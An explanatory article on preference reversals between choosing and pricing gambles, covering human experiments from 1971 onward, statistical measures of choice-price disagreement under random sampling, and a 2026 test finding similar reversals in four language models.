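# Preference reversals between choosing and pricing gambles in language models

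## The choice-and-pricing test and its results in people

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the gamble they rejected. Psychologists found the pattern in people around 1970. Economists have argued over it ever since, because the standard theory of choice under risk does not allow it, and in 2026 researchers tested for it directly in language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The basic design has stayed the same throughout. It needs a pair of bets like this one:

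- an 8/9 chance of winning $4, and otherwise nothing;
- a 1/9 chance of winning $40, and otherwise nothing.

The test uses two bets: the P-bet, which offers a high probability of a modest prize, and the dollar bet, which offers a low probability of a large one. In the choice task, a person sees both bets and picks one to play. In the pricing task, the person sees one bet at a time and states what it is worth in money. Someone who picks the P-bet but prices it at $3 and the dollar bet at $6 has made a standard reversal. In an opposite reversal, the person picks the dollar bet but puts the higher price on the P-bet.

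People often do this. With this pair, 71% of participants chose the P-bet and 67% put the higher price on the dollar bet. These figures come from a 1990 review by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, as cited in *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2015). If everyone answered both questions, at least 38% of the group chose the P-bet and also priced the dollar bet higher, because 71 and 67 add up to 138, which is 38 more than 100.

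### What consistent answers look like

A gamble is a list of possible payoffs, each with a probability. Its expected value is the average of those payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. The P-bet's expected value is 8/9 × $4, or about $3.56, and the dollar bet's is 1/9 × $40, or about $4.44. A risk-neutral agent cares only about expected value, so it picks the dollar bet in the choice task and also prices it higher, at $4.44 against $3.56 for the P-bet.

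Most people are not risk-neutral, and decision theory doesn't require them to be. It represents an agent's preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options the agent prefers. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, adds a rule for gambles, which is to give each sum of money a utility and average those utilities, weighted by probability. Suppose an agent's utility for a sum of money is its square root. Four dollars then has a utility of 2, and forty dollars has a utility of about 6.32, so a prize ten times as large has only a little over three times the utility. The P-bet's expected utility is 8/9 × 2, or about 1.78, and the dollar bet's is 1/9 × 6.32, or about 0.70, so this agent chooses the P-bet.

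An agent's price for a gamble is its certainty equivalent, the sure sum the agent judges exactly as good as the gamble. Under square-root utility, the P-bet's utility of 1.78 corresponds to a sure sum of 1.78 squared, or about $3.16. The same calculation gives about $0.49 for the dollar bet, so the agent who chose the P-bet also prices it higher.

An expected-utility agent can prefer either bet, but it must rank the two the same way when choosing and when pricing. If it chooses the P-bet, that bet has the higher utility. Each bet's certainty equivalent has, by definition, the same utility as the bet, and more money always has more utility, so the P-bet also has the larger certainty equivalent. This holds however cautious the agent is. If utility is money raised to some power, the two bets are equally good at a power of about 0.90, where both are worth about $3.51. Below that power the agent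 prefers the P-bet, and above it the dollar bet, in both its choice and its prices.

Experimenters cannot observe certainty equivalents, so they ask for one of two prices. The selling price is the smallest sum for which the owner of a gamble would give it up. Willingness to pay is the largest sum someone would pay to obtain it. The square-root agent is indifferent between keeping the P-bet and selling it for $3.16, so the bet's selling price equals its certainty equivalent. Willingness to pay differs slightly, because the buyer's money is gone whether the bet wins or loses. Someone who buys the dollar bet for $3 stands to gain $37 or lose $3, whereas the same bet in the choice task offers her $40 or nothing.

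The test is based on procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ranking. "Which of these would you rather play?" and "What is the least you would take for each?" both seem to measure which bet a person prefers. If they lead to different rankings, a researcher has no obvious reason to trust one over the other.

### The first experiments

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, set out to find reversals. Their earlier work had suggested that probabilities influence choices most and payoffs influence prices most, so they reasoned that a suitable pair of bets should lead people to choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reported three experiments with such pairs. The bets carried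 small losses as well as prizes, and the two bets in a pair had the same or nearly the same expected value. In one pair, the P-bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their expected values were $3.95 and $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then stated a selling price for each bet on its own. They were paid for taking part, but nobody played the bets. The published results cover six pairs. Students chose the P-bet 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they later asked more for the dollar bet. When they chose the dollar bet, they later asked more for the P-bet only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the dollar bet higher every time they had chosen the P-bet.

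Lichtenstein and Slovic asked the students to rate the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). P-bet choices that ended in a reversal had an average rating of 3.10, about the same as the 3.06 for P-bet choices that matched the prices. The reversals therefore don't seem to have come from students choosing at random between bets they hardly cared about.

The prices show that students mainly overpriced the dollar bets. On average they priced these bets $3.56 above expected value and the P-bets 7 cents below it. A bet with a $16 prize leaves more room for overpricing than one with a top prize of $4, for which it is hard to ask much more than $3.95.

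The second experiment replaced selling prices with willingness to pay, used 49 pairs, and again involved no real play. Standard reversals fell to 51% of P-bet choices in the 66 students whose results the paper charts, and opposite reversals rose to 27% of dollar-bet choices. The buyers no longer overpriced the dollar bets, offering an average of 4 cents below expected value. The paper notes that selling prices oddly produced more reversals, even though theory allows reversals with buying prices but not with selling prices. A buyer and a chooser face different outcomes, so a person with a suitably curved utility function could choose one bet and offer more for the other without being inconsistent.

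### Paying people to state their true price

Both experiments invite an obvious complaint. A student with nothing at stake may not think very hard, and a seller may ask for more than a bet is worth out of ordinary bargaining habit. The usual remedy is a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, introduced as a way to measure utility. In the selling version it goes like this:

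1. The experimenter gives the participant a bet, and the participant states a selling price.
2. A random device, such as a roulette wheel, produces a counteroffer that the stated price cannot influence.
3. If the counteroffer equals or exceeds the stated price, the participant sells the bet and receives the counteroffer.
4. If the counteroffer is lower, the participant keeps the bet and plays it.

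The third step matters most because the seller receives the counteroffer, never her own stated price. Suppose the dollar bet is worth $5 to its owner. If she asks for $8 and the wheel offers $6, she keeps a bet worth $5 when she could have had $6. If she asks for $2 and the wheel offers $3, she has to sell a $5 bet for $3. Any counteroffer between her stated price and $5 costs her money in this way, and any other counteroffer leaves her where an honest price would have. She therefore does best to state what the bet is worth to her.

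Lichtenstein and Slovic used this procedure in their third experiment, with 14 male undergraduates tested one at a time. The students played the bets for real, for winnings of between 80 cents and $8. They chose between the bets in each of the six pairs three times, and the pricing task also had three rounds. In the last round of each task, the experimenter reminded the students of their earlier answers and asked for final, binding ones. Only the final answers counted. Standard reversals still followed 56% of P-bet choices, and opposite reversals followed 11% of dollar-bet choices. Eleven students made at least one standard reversal. The experimenter later interviewed eleven students and pressed them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit the pattern to drain their points, and two insisted that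 their original answers reflected how they really felt.

### The casino

The 14 students were a small group, and $8 was not much money. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran their next study on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in downtown Las Vegas, where a professional dealer operated the game for ten weeks with a computer screen and a roulette wheel. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), an institute bulletin, describes the study, and a journal version followed in 1973. Anyone could play. The 44 people who finished at least one game included seven Las Vegas dealers, a mathematician, an Air Force pilot and a sheep rancher. A full game took one to four hours. Players bought 250 chips with their own money and chose what each chip was worth. No one chose more than 25 cents, but the biggest winner finished $83.50 ahead and the biggest loser $82.75 behind.

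Each game had ten pairs of favourable bets. In one pair, the P-bet gave a 10/12 chance of winning 9 chips and a 2/12 chance of losing 3, and the dollar bet gave a 3/12 chance of winning 91 chips and a 9/12 chance of losing 21. Both have an expected value of 7 chips. Players first chose between the bets in each pair and played the ones they chose, then priced every bet under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. The dealer instructed them to raise a price until they no longer cared whether they sold the bet or played it. The researchers set the range of counteroffers so that a player who always stated the expected value would gain the most on average, and charged an entrance fee that cancelled this gain.

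In 484 usable pairs of answers, players chose the P-bet 229 times and priced the dollar bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%). They chose the dollar bet 255 times and priced the P-bet higher in 25 of those cases (10%). The 81% rate is nearly as high as in the first student experiment, and these players were gambling with their own money.

| Study | Participants | Price | Stakes | Standard reversals, share of P-bet choices | Opposite reversals, share of dollar-bet choices |
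|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, first experiment | 173 students | selling | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, second experiment | 66 students | buying | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, third experiment | 14 students | selling | real | 56% | 11% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, casino, favourable bets | 44 casino players | selling | real | 81% | 10% |

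The casino game also had ten pairs of losing bets, each the mirror image of a favourable one, which tested two explanations that the earlier experiments could not. With favourable bets, players might have set high prices because they hoped to get more money from the dealer, or because they enjoyed playing and a high price kept the bet in their hands. Both motives push prices up. With losing bets, the price was what the player would pay to be rid of the bet. The researchers predicted that the large possible loss would make people pay too much to escape the dollar bet, producing the opposite reversals. Players chose the losing dollar bet over the losing P-bet 112 times, and in 85 of those cases (76%) they then priced the dollar bet as the worse of the two, as predicted. Anyone who wanted to overcharge the dealer or to keep playing would have priced it the other way. The evidence for losing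 bets is thinner, though, because the researchers excluded 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly ones in which a player had put a positive price on one bet and a negative price on the other.

### Economists try to make it go away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that, if these data held up, people might not be maximising anything, even in the simplest choices. Their paper *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

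Grether and Plott listed explanations that would leave economic theory intact and tried to eliminate them. Collins and James (2015) recount in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* that one of these was hypothetical incentives. Most of the psychologists' students had gambled with imaginary money, and economists tend to discount answers given with no money at stake. Another was income effects. If an experimenter pays out after every bet, a participant who wins early is richer by the time she reaches the later questions, and a richer person may reasonably take more risk. She would then be choosing and pricing gambles at different levels of wealth. Grether and Plott dealt with this by paying for a single decision, drawn at random from the whole session. Any decision could determine the payment, so participants had reason to take each one seriously, but their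 wealth didn't change during the session.

People still reversed their preferences when real money was at stake, and Grether and Plott's 1979 experiment became known for finding that real incentives made reversals more frequent. *Preference Reversals* (2010) reports that incentives changed the aggregate rates little, both in the casino and in the 1979 study. These descriptions need not conflict, because the reversal rate can be calculated as a share of P-bet choosers or of everyone. Suppose that 50 people out of 100 choose the P-bet and 25 of them reverse. The rate is 50% among P-bet choosers and 25% among everyone. If real money then leads ten of the consistent P-bet choosers to choose the dollar bet and price it higher, the same 25 people still reverse. The rate among everyone stays at 25%, but the rate among P-bet choosers rises to 62.5%. Most of the older literature reports the rate among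 P-bet choosers, as does the table above, and comparing two such rates can mislead when the groups differ in how often they chose the P-bet.

Researchers also suspected the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. It places each bet inside a second lottery, the random counteroffer, so stating the true price is best only for people whose ranking of two gambles stays the same when each becomes one branch of a larger gamble. People are known to violate this condition, which economists call the independence axiom. James Cox and Seth Epstein therefore dropped the random counteroffers in 1989. Their participants priced both bets in a pair, played the one they had priced higher, and sold the other to the experimenters for a flat fee. Collins and James report that reversals appeared under this scheme too. They note one exception, a 1996 study in which Cox and Grether had people value the bets in markets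 with several traders. Reversals became less common there, but a market price is not one person's private judgement.

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) compiled 323 past experiments that compare choices with valuations, and 424 more from two recent papers that collected both from the same people. In roughly 70 to 80% of them, the safer option did better in the choice task than in the valuations. This pattern is hard to dispute, but the economists doubt that it proves people's preferences are unstable, since noise in the answers could account for a good part of it.

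### What changes when a language model answers

An experimenter can also give this test to a language model by asking it both questions and recording its choice and two prices. Three facts about language models affect what the answers mean.

A model's answer is a random draw. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every fragment that might come next. The software picks one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If an experimenter gives the same model the opening pair of bets a hundred times, in the same words, the model may pick the P-bet seventy times and the dollar bet thirty times, and its prices will vary too. People's answers also vary, which is partly why the students in the third experiment of 1971 went through everything three times. But an experimenter can rarely ask one person the same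 question a hundred times, and with a model this takes a few minutes.

A model also keeps no memory between separate calls. A call is a single request to the model, and the model works only from the text in that request. If the choice and pricing questions go out in separate calls, the price cannot depend on the earlier choice unless the experimenter includes that choice in the second request. The students in 1971 did an hour of other work between the two tasks, which may have dulled their memory of what they had picked but could not erase it. A student who remembered choosing the P-bet could adjust a price to match.

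Some models reason before they answer, generating working text, sometimes at length, that the final answer then depends on. Providers often let the user choose how much reasoning the model does, and this level is the reasoning setting. It could matter a great deal for simple bets. Each expected value in the opening pair takes one multiplication, and a model that works out $3.56 and $4.44 before it chooses, and again before it prices, can easily rank the bets the same way both times. However, the working text is itself sampled at random, so reasoning does not guarantee the same answer on every call.

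Reversals are therefore harder to count in a language model than they were in Oregon or Las Vegas, where researchers could compare a player's choice with the same player's prices. When a hundred choices and a hundred prices are sampled in separate calls, any of the choices could be matched with any of the prices. If the model picks the P-bet seventy times in a hundred, its choices will sometimes conflict with its prices by chance alone.

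## Scoring disagreement when answers are random

Choices and prices come from separate calls, so no choice is matched to a particular price, and a score has to be calculated from the full set of choices and the full set of prices. A 2026 test of four language models used 25,920 calls and reduced the choices and prices to two numbers for each pair of bets.

The choice share, c, is the fraction of sampled choices in which the model picks the P-bet. The price share, v, is the probability that a sampled price for the P-bet exceeds a sampled price for the dollar bet, counting each tie as one half.

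Suppose the experimenter makes ten calls for each question. The model picks the P-bet in eight of them, so c is 0.8. It prices the P-bet at $3.50 every time, and it prices the dollar bet at $3 three times, $3.50 once and $4.50 six times. Matching every price for one bet with every price for the other gives 100 comparisons. The P-bet has the higher price in 30 of them, the dollar bet has the higher price in 60, and 10 are ties. Half of the ties go to each bet, so v is 0.35.

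### The disagreement rate

Now draw one of the choices at random, and independently draw one price for each bet. The disagreement rate is the probability that the choice and the price comparison rank the two bets differently. Because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

disagreement rate = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term is the probability of a standard reversal, in which the model chooses the P-bet but prices the dollar bet higher. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.65, or 0.52. The second term is the probability of an opposite reversal, 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.07. The disagreement rate is their sum, 0.59. If someone used one call to pick a bet and one more to price each bet, the pick would conflict with the prices 59% of the time.

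Subtracting the second term from the first leaves c − v, because the products of c and v cancel. Standard reversals therefore outnumber opposite ones exactly when c is larger than v. O'Donoghue and colleagues note the same identity for human experiments, where c is the proportion of people who choose the safer bet and v is the proportion who price it higher.

### The minimum disagreement

The figure of 0.59 comes from matching choices with prices at random. The most favourable matching would still produce 45 conflicts in 100. If 80 of 100 choices favour the P-bet but only 35 of 100 price comparisons do, at most 35 of the P-bet choices can be matched with a comparison that agrees, and the other 45 must conflict. The 20 choices of the dollar bet can all be matched with comparisons that favour the dollar bet, so they need not add any conflicts.

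The same argument works for any c and v. In a given matching, let b be the share of cases in which the choice and the prices both favour the P-bet, s the share of standard reversals and o the share of opposite ones. Then c = b + s and v = b + o, so s − o always equals c − v, however the experimenter matches the answers. The total s + o cannot be smaller than the gap between s and o, which gives

minimum disagreement = |c − v|

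The bars mean that the sign doesn't matter. In the example, the minimum disagreement rate is 0.45, but the same answers could be matched in a way that raises it to 0.85, so the two shares alone leave a wide range of possible rates.

### What the total rate cannot tell

A model that answers both tasks at random chooses the P-bet half the time and, independently, prices it higher half the time. Its disagreement rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. This rate is high, but the two tasks don't conflict, because neither the choices nor the prices favour either bet overall.

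| c | v | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals | Disagreement rate | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A model with c = 0.5 and v = 0 also scores 0.5, although it always prices the dollar bet higher. When the choices split evenly, the disagreement rate is 0.5 whatever the prices are.

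A benchmark for noise alone helps here. If choices and prices both favour the P-bet with the same probability p, the disagreement rate is 2p(1 − p). That is 0.18 when p is 0.9, 0.32 when p is 0.8 and 0.5 when p is 0.5. It is also how often a model would contradict itself if it answered the choice question twice. When c and v differ, the rate splits exactly into three parts:

disagreement rate = c(1 − c) + v(1 − v) + (c − v)²

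The first part comes from variation in the choices, the second from variation in the prices, and the third from the gap between c and v. For c = 0.8 and v = 0.35, the parts are about 0.16, 0.23 and 0.20, which total 0.59. Closing the gap without changing the randomness within each task would still leave about two thirds of that total.

The minimum disagreement removes this problem but is biased upward in small samples. Suppose the true c and v are both 0.5, so the true minimum is zero. Ten choices might easily split six to four or seven to three, and the estimate of v from the prices will miss 0.5 as well. Because the minimum ignores the sign of the gap, these errors don't cancel out over repeated experiments. If prices vary smoothly, a standard calculation with ten answers per question puts the average measured minimum at about 0.16. The disagreement rate has no such bias because its errors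 in the two directions do average out. An experimenter therefore needs both figures and should also record the direction of the gap.

### Stable preferences can give different shares

A consistent model's c and v can differ by more than sampling error if its choices and prices are not equally noisy. For decades, economists took a significant difference between the proportion of people who chose the safer bet and the proportion who priced it higher as evidence against stable preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this inference requires the extra assumption of equal noise.

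In this account, a person has one fixed value for each bet, and noise disturbs it each time she answers. Suppose the P-bet is worth 50 cents more to her than the dollar bet. In the choice task, noise adds an error to this gap, and she picks the dollar bet whenever the error makes the gap negative. The price comparison works the same way, but its errors may be larger or smaller.

If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with a standard deviation of $2 in the choice task and 50 cents in the price comparison, she chooses the P-bet about 60% of the time and prices it higher about 84% of the time. Opposite reversals would then outnumber standard ones by more than three to one, although her underlying preference never changes. Swapping the two noise levels would make standard reversals more common by the same ratio. Noise alone can therefore produce an imbalance between the two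 kinds of reversal, in either direction.

In this model, stable preferences require only that the two shares, c and v, lie on the same side of one half. If the P-bet is worth more to her and errors are equally likely to go either way, an error goes against the P-bet at most half the time, and only some of those errors are large enough to flip her answer. So she must choose the P-bet at least half the time and price it higher at least half the time. The reverse holds if she values the dollar bet more.

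This same-side condition depends on how the errors are distributed. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if the errors are only required to average zero, any combination of shares strictly between 0 and 1 is possible. Rare large errors in one direction can balance frequent small ones in the other, while the small ones decide most answers. The condition requires the errors to have the same median in both tasks, but they don't have to be symmetric.

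### What the human data allow

Experiments on people add another difficulty because each share is an average over a group. Suppose half of a group values the P-bet more, always chooses it, and prices it higher half the time. The other half values the dollar bet more, chooses it half the time, and always prices it higher. Everyone satisfies the same-side condition, but the group chooses the P-bet 75% of the time and prices it higher only 25% of the time, which would look like a large preference reversal.

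If researchers assume only that each person's errors are symmetric, the two group shares can differ by any amount up to one half. If they also assume that noise is unrelated to what people prefer, fewer pairs of shares are possible, and groups like the one above are ruled out. If preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average, the group must satisfy the same-side condition, as an individual does.

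O'Donoghue and colleagues checked these regions against their two collections of past experiments. Of the 323 earlier experiments, 314 came from the preference-reversal literature. The other nine compared a single choice with the same choice inside a price list, in which people choose between a gamble and a series of changing amounts. The 424 newer experiments have the advantage of linking each person's choice to their own valuation. An experiment can fall outside a region by chance, so the table also gives the share that did so by a statistically significant margin.

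| Assumptions besides stable preferences | What the shares must satisfy | 323 earlier experiments: outside (significantly) | 424 linked experiments: outside (significantly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | no more than one half apart | 11% (3%) | 1% (0%) |
| Also, noise unrelated to preferences | an intermediate region | 16% (9%) | 4% (0.5%) |
| Also, preferences symmetric around their average | same side of one half | 45% (20%) | 23% (12%) |

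By comparison, the traditional test of equal shares rejects stable preferences in 67% of the earlier experiments and 55% of the linked ones. Most of this apparent evidence against stable preferences disappears once a test allows choices and valuations to differ in how noisy they are.

Passing this test is weak evidence that people's preferences are stable, because half or more of all possible results would pass. The linked data allow a sharper test. The economists sorted the 424 experiments into 84 groups, each combining one valuation task with several different choices. They assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed and estimated the average preference in each group twice, once from choices and once from valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 77% of groups by one statistical method and 82% by another.

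The differences had no consistent direction. Choices were more cautious than valuations in 54% of groupings by the first method and 48% by the second. When people compared a sure sum with a gamble, they tended to be more cautious in their choices if the gamble had two outcomes and in their valuations if it had three. They showed no clear tendency when comparing two gambles with two outcomes each, which is the comparison closest to a P-bet against a dollar bet.

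These rejections also depend on assuming normal distributions, which the data make somewhat doubtful. The median valuation was $2.77 away from the average on a common scale, but the two would be equal in a symmetric distribution. The linked studies used price lists, and none asked for separate selling prices for a P-bet and a dollar bet, so their mixed directions are weak evidence about what happens when someone simply names a price.

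### Asking the same people many times

The closest human counterpart to sampling a model repeatedly is a pair of experiments in which people answered the same questions many times. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, treated each person's preferences as probabilities and averaged out the noise to test whether reversals would remain.

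Random variation in people's choices can look like a systematic preference reversal. Suppose 100 people choose each of two bets half the time when offered the pair. Both bets also have the same middle value, which is the sure sum that people would take over the bet exactly half the time. Suppose they are then offered a larger sure sum, and still prefer the dollar bet to it 27% of the time and the P-bet 7% of the time, because their feelings about the dollar bet vary more. Some will choose in a circle, taking the dollar bet over the money, the money over the P-bet, and the P-bet over the dollar bet. The chance of this is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6%, while the chance of the opposite circle is only about 2.6%. An experimenter would see about 13 people choosing in the first circle and 3 in the opposite one, enough for a significant result, even though the group has no underlying inconsistency.

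Loomes and Pogrebna therefore had to estimate each person's middle values. In their second experiment, 184 people at the University of Warwick chose eight times between a P-bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a dollar bet with a 25% chance of £50. They also chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times for every sum. These choices alone gave an estimate of each bet's middle value. Finally, they stated a value for each bet directly four times, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. To make the tasks feel as similar as possible, the researchers avoided words like "price" and "selling", started every answer at zero on a slider and mixed the valuations in with the choices.

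When values were inferred from choices, only 13 people showed a reversal, 12 of them in the standard direction. When the median of each person's four stated values was used instead, 118 people did, 117 of them in the standard direction. Comparing medians roughly applies the same-side condition to one person at a time, although four valuations per person is a small sample. Eighty-five people chose the P-bet all eight times but gave the dollar bet a median value above £12, the most the P-bet could pay.

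Taking medians should reduce noise around a fixed preference. The median stated values still produced a very large effect, so such noise cannot be the main cause. The stated values were also systematic, in that people who put a high value on one dollar bet also put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order on both bets). The £50 bet had an average value of £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when stated. The P-bet's average was £8.18 when inferred and £8.87 when stated.

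The two papers support different conclusions, but they address different questions. The 323 earlier experiments mostly provide one choice and one set of prices per person, which makes it hard to tell noise from instability. The Warwick data repeat the questions and show clear instability. However, the direct comparison covers only one pair of bets, so we can't tell from it how many of the earlier experiments would show the same instability if their questions were repeated.

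### One model and one pair of bets

O'Donoghue and colleagues derive the same-side condition for an individual but never apply it to one, because experiments almost never collect enough repeated answers from a single person. A language model can be called repeatedly to collect enough answers, though extending the condition to a model is an inference, not a published result. The model case is simpler than the human one because there is no need to average over different people. For one model, one wording and one pair of bets, c and v should be on the same side of one half if the answers reflect a stable preference plus noise.

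The example with c = 0.8 and v = 0.35 fails this condition, but ten samples are too few to be sure. The standard error of c, its typical sampling error, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10, or about 0.13. The economists' statistical test requires both shares to be at least 1.645 standard errors from one half, on opposite sides. The choice share is about 2.4 standard errors away, so it passes, but only narrowly, since a fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses about 5.5% of the time. The price share does not pass. If the experimenter pairs up the prices to make ten independent comparisons, the standard error of v is about 0.15, so 0.35 is only one standard error below one half. Using all 100 comparisons would help only a little, because they still come from just 20 prices. She would need nearly 30 calls per question before shares of 0.8 and 0.35 could both pass.

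Averaging over many pairs of bets doesn't solve this, because it brings back the problem of mixed groups, with pairs of bets in place of people. A model could satisfy the condition on every pair and still have average shares of 0.75 and 0.25, if its prices were noisy on the pairs where it favoured the P-bet and its choices were noisy on the others. The condition therefore has to be checked on each pair, since averages can only support the looser limit that the two shares differ by at most one half.

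A single model could contain a similar mixture, answering some calls as a cautious gambler would and others as a bold one would. Separate calls would then resemble separate people, and the shares could again differ by as much as one half. The example's gap of 0.45 would fall just within that limit. The model as a whole might still not count as having a stable preference, since the stable preferences would belong to the two gamblers.

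Prices could also violate the assumption about errors. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1986 suggestion by Kenneth MacCrimmon and Michael Smith that people who are unsure what a bet is worth can overprice the dollar bet by far more than the P-bet. Such errors would lower v without changing c, and could take v below one half. But an error that pushes prices the same way on most calls is a systematic difference between the two tasks, which the test is meant to detect.

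### Separate calls or a single session

The experimenter could avoid the matching problem by asking for the choice and both prices in one conversation. Each choice then has its own prices, so she can count reversals directly, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their students. But a model that has just picked the P-bet may price it higher only to be consistent with that choice.

The minimum disagreement can help detect whether an earlier answer influences a later one. Suppose that in separate calls a model chooses the P-bet 80% of the time (c = 0.8) and prices it higher 35% of the time (v = 0.35), but its choices and prices disagree only 10% of the time when both questions are asked in one session. Chance pairing can't explain the drop, because the separate answers would disagree at least 45% of the time however they were paired. If the choice came first, in the same words as before, then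 c should still be 0.8. The model must therefore have priced the P-bet higher in at least 70% of sessions, at least twice the rate in separate calls. Asking for prices first in half of the sessions would show whether prices also influence choices.

O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of answer from the same human participants. Linking each person's answers separates differences between people from noise. Repeated calls to one model with the same wording have no such lasting differences. In a single session, any link between the answers may come from the model reading its earlier text. A low disagreement rate could then mean that the model has consistent preferences, or just that it avoids contradicting itself. Collecting the two answers in separate calls rules out the second explanation.

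Separate calls also make a fuller version of the Warwick experiment practical. Loomes and Pogrebna would ideally have repeated every choice about ten times, but they estimated that this could take four or five hundred choices for a single pair of bets, too many to ask of a volunteer. An experimenter can put that many choices to a model, and could then infer each bet's value from the model's choices between the bet and sure sums and compare it with the price the model states directly.

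## The direct test on four language models in 2026

In spring 2026, an experimenter ran the choice-and-pricing test on four language models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models often chose the P-bet but, in separate calls, priced the dollar bet higher. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest cut the disagreement rate from 48.4% to 30.7%, and most of the remaining disagreements were still standard reversals.

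### The design

The experimenter asked each model three questions about every pair of bets: which bet it preferred, what price it would sell the P-bet for, and what price it would sell the dollar bet for. The experimenter asked each question ten times, each time in a fresh call. The ten choices gave the choice share, c, and the twenty prices gave the price share, v.

In some of the 28 test pairs, the two bets had nearly the same expected value. In the rest, either the P-bet or the dollar bet had a modestly higher expected value. This variety matters because risk neutrality gives a reason to rank one bet higher only when the expected values differ.

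The largest prizes ran from $10.04 to $32.65. With sums this small, a gap of a few cents between two prices may just be rounding, so the experimenter counted prices within 25 cents of each other as a tie.

Another eight pairs served as dominance checks, in which one bet is better than the other whatever a person's attitude to risk. For instance, a 50% chance of $10 dominates a 40% chance of $8 because both the chance and the prize are larger. Anyone who wants more money should choose the dominant bet and price it higher.

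The questions came in three formats. The primary format used neutral wording and gave probabilities as decimals. The second kept the neutral wording but gave probabilities as fractions in a bulleted list. The third used decimals but described the choice in terms of ownership. This makes choosing more like pricing, because a seller owns the bet she is pricing, while someone choosing between two bets normally owns neither.

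Four models, two reasoning settings, three formats and 36 pairs make 864 combinations. With 30 calls for each, the total is 25,920 calls. The main results use only the 28 test pairs in the primary format, which gives 112 combinations of model and pair, or 3,360 calls, at each reasoning setting.

### How often choices and prices disagreed

| Measure, primary format | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
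|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Standard reversals | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Opposite reversals | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Standard reversals were about four times as common as opposite ones, and nearly five times as common at the highest setting. Guessing would produce both equally often, so the 48.4% reversal rate does not look like guesswork, though it is close to the 50% that guessing would give.

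The minimum disagreement is also evidence against guessing. At the lowest reasoning setting, it was more than twice the roughly 16% expected from guessing with ten answers per question.

The models picked the P-bet more often than they priced it higher, by an average (the mean of c − v) of 29.4 points at the lowest setting and 20.1 at the highest. Unlike the minimum, this average has no upward bias in small samples.

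The average minimum is larger than the average of c − v because c − v was negative in some combinations. At the lowest setting, gaps towards the P-bet contributed 31.8 points to the average minimum and gaps towards the dollar bet contributed 2.4, since the two must add up to 34.2 and differ by 29.4. At the highest setting, the contributions were 23.6 and 3.5 points. Chance alone could account for the 2.4 and 3.5 points, so these averages give little evidence that the models systematically reversed in the opposite direction on any pairs.

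### Compared with people

The human studies usually report reversals as a share of P-bet choices, while the model figures are shares of all answers. The comparison below shows two of the human studies' results converted to shares of all answers.

| Group | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first experiment of 1971 | 42% | 3% | 45% |
| Casino players, favourable bets | 38% | 5% | 43% |
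| Four models, lowest reasoning setting | 39% | 10% | 48% |
| Four models, highest reasoning setting | 25% | 5% | 31% |

At their lowest reasoning setting, the models reversed much like the people who gambled in Las Vegas. The casino figures match each player's choice with that player's own prices, while the model score matches choices and prices at random. Matching the casino answers at random would give 40.6% standard and 7.5% opposite reversals, or about 48% in total, if none of the players' prices tied. That is almost exactly the models' rate, but the close match is probably a coincidence, because the bets were different and a different set of pairs could easily have moved either figure by several points. It is safer to conclude only that the models reversed about as often as people do and mostly in the same direction.

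### What more reasoning changed

All four models gave more consistent answers at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest. Claude Opus 4.7 improved the most and GPT-5.5 the least, with the DeepSeek and Google models in between. This order is weak evidence of which model reasons better, because each provider decides what its lowest and highest settings do, and one provider's lowest setting may already allow more reasoning than another's. A model whose two settings are close together would show a small improvement for that reason alone.

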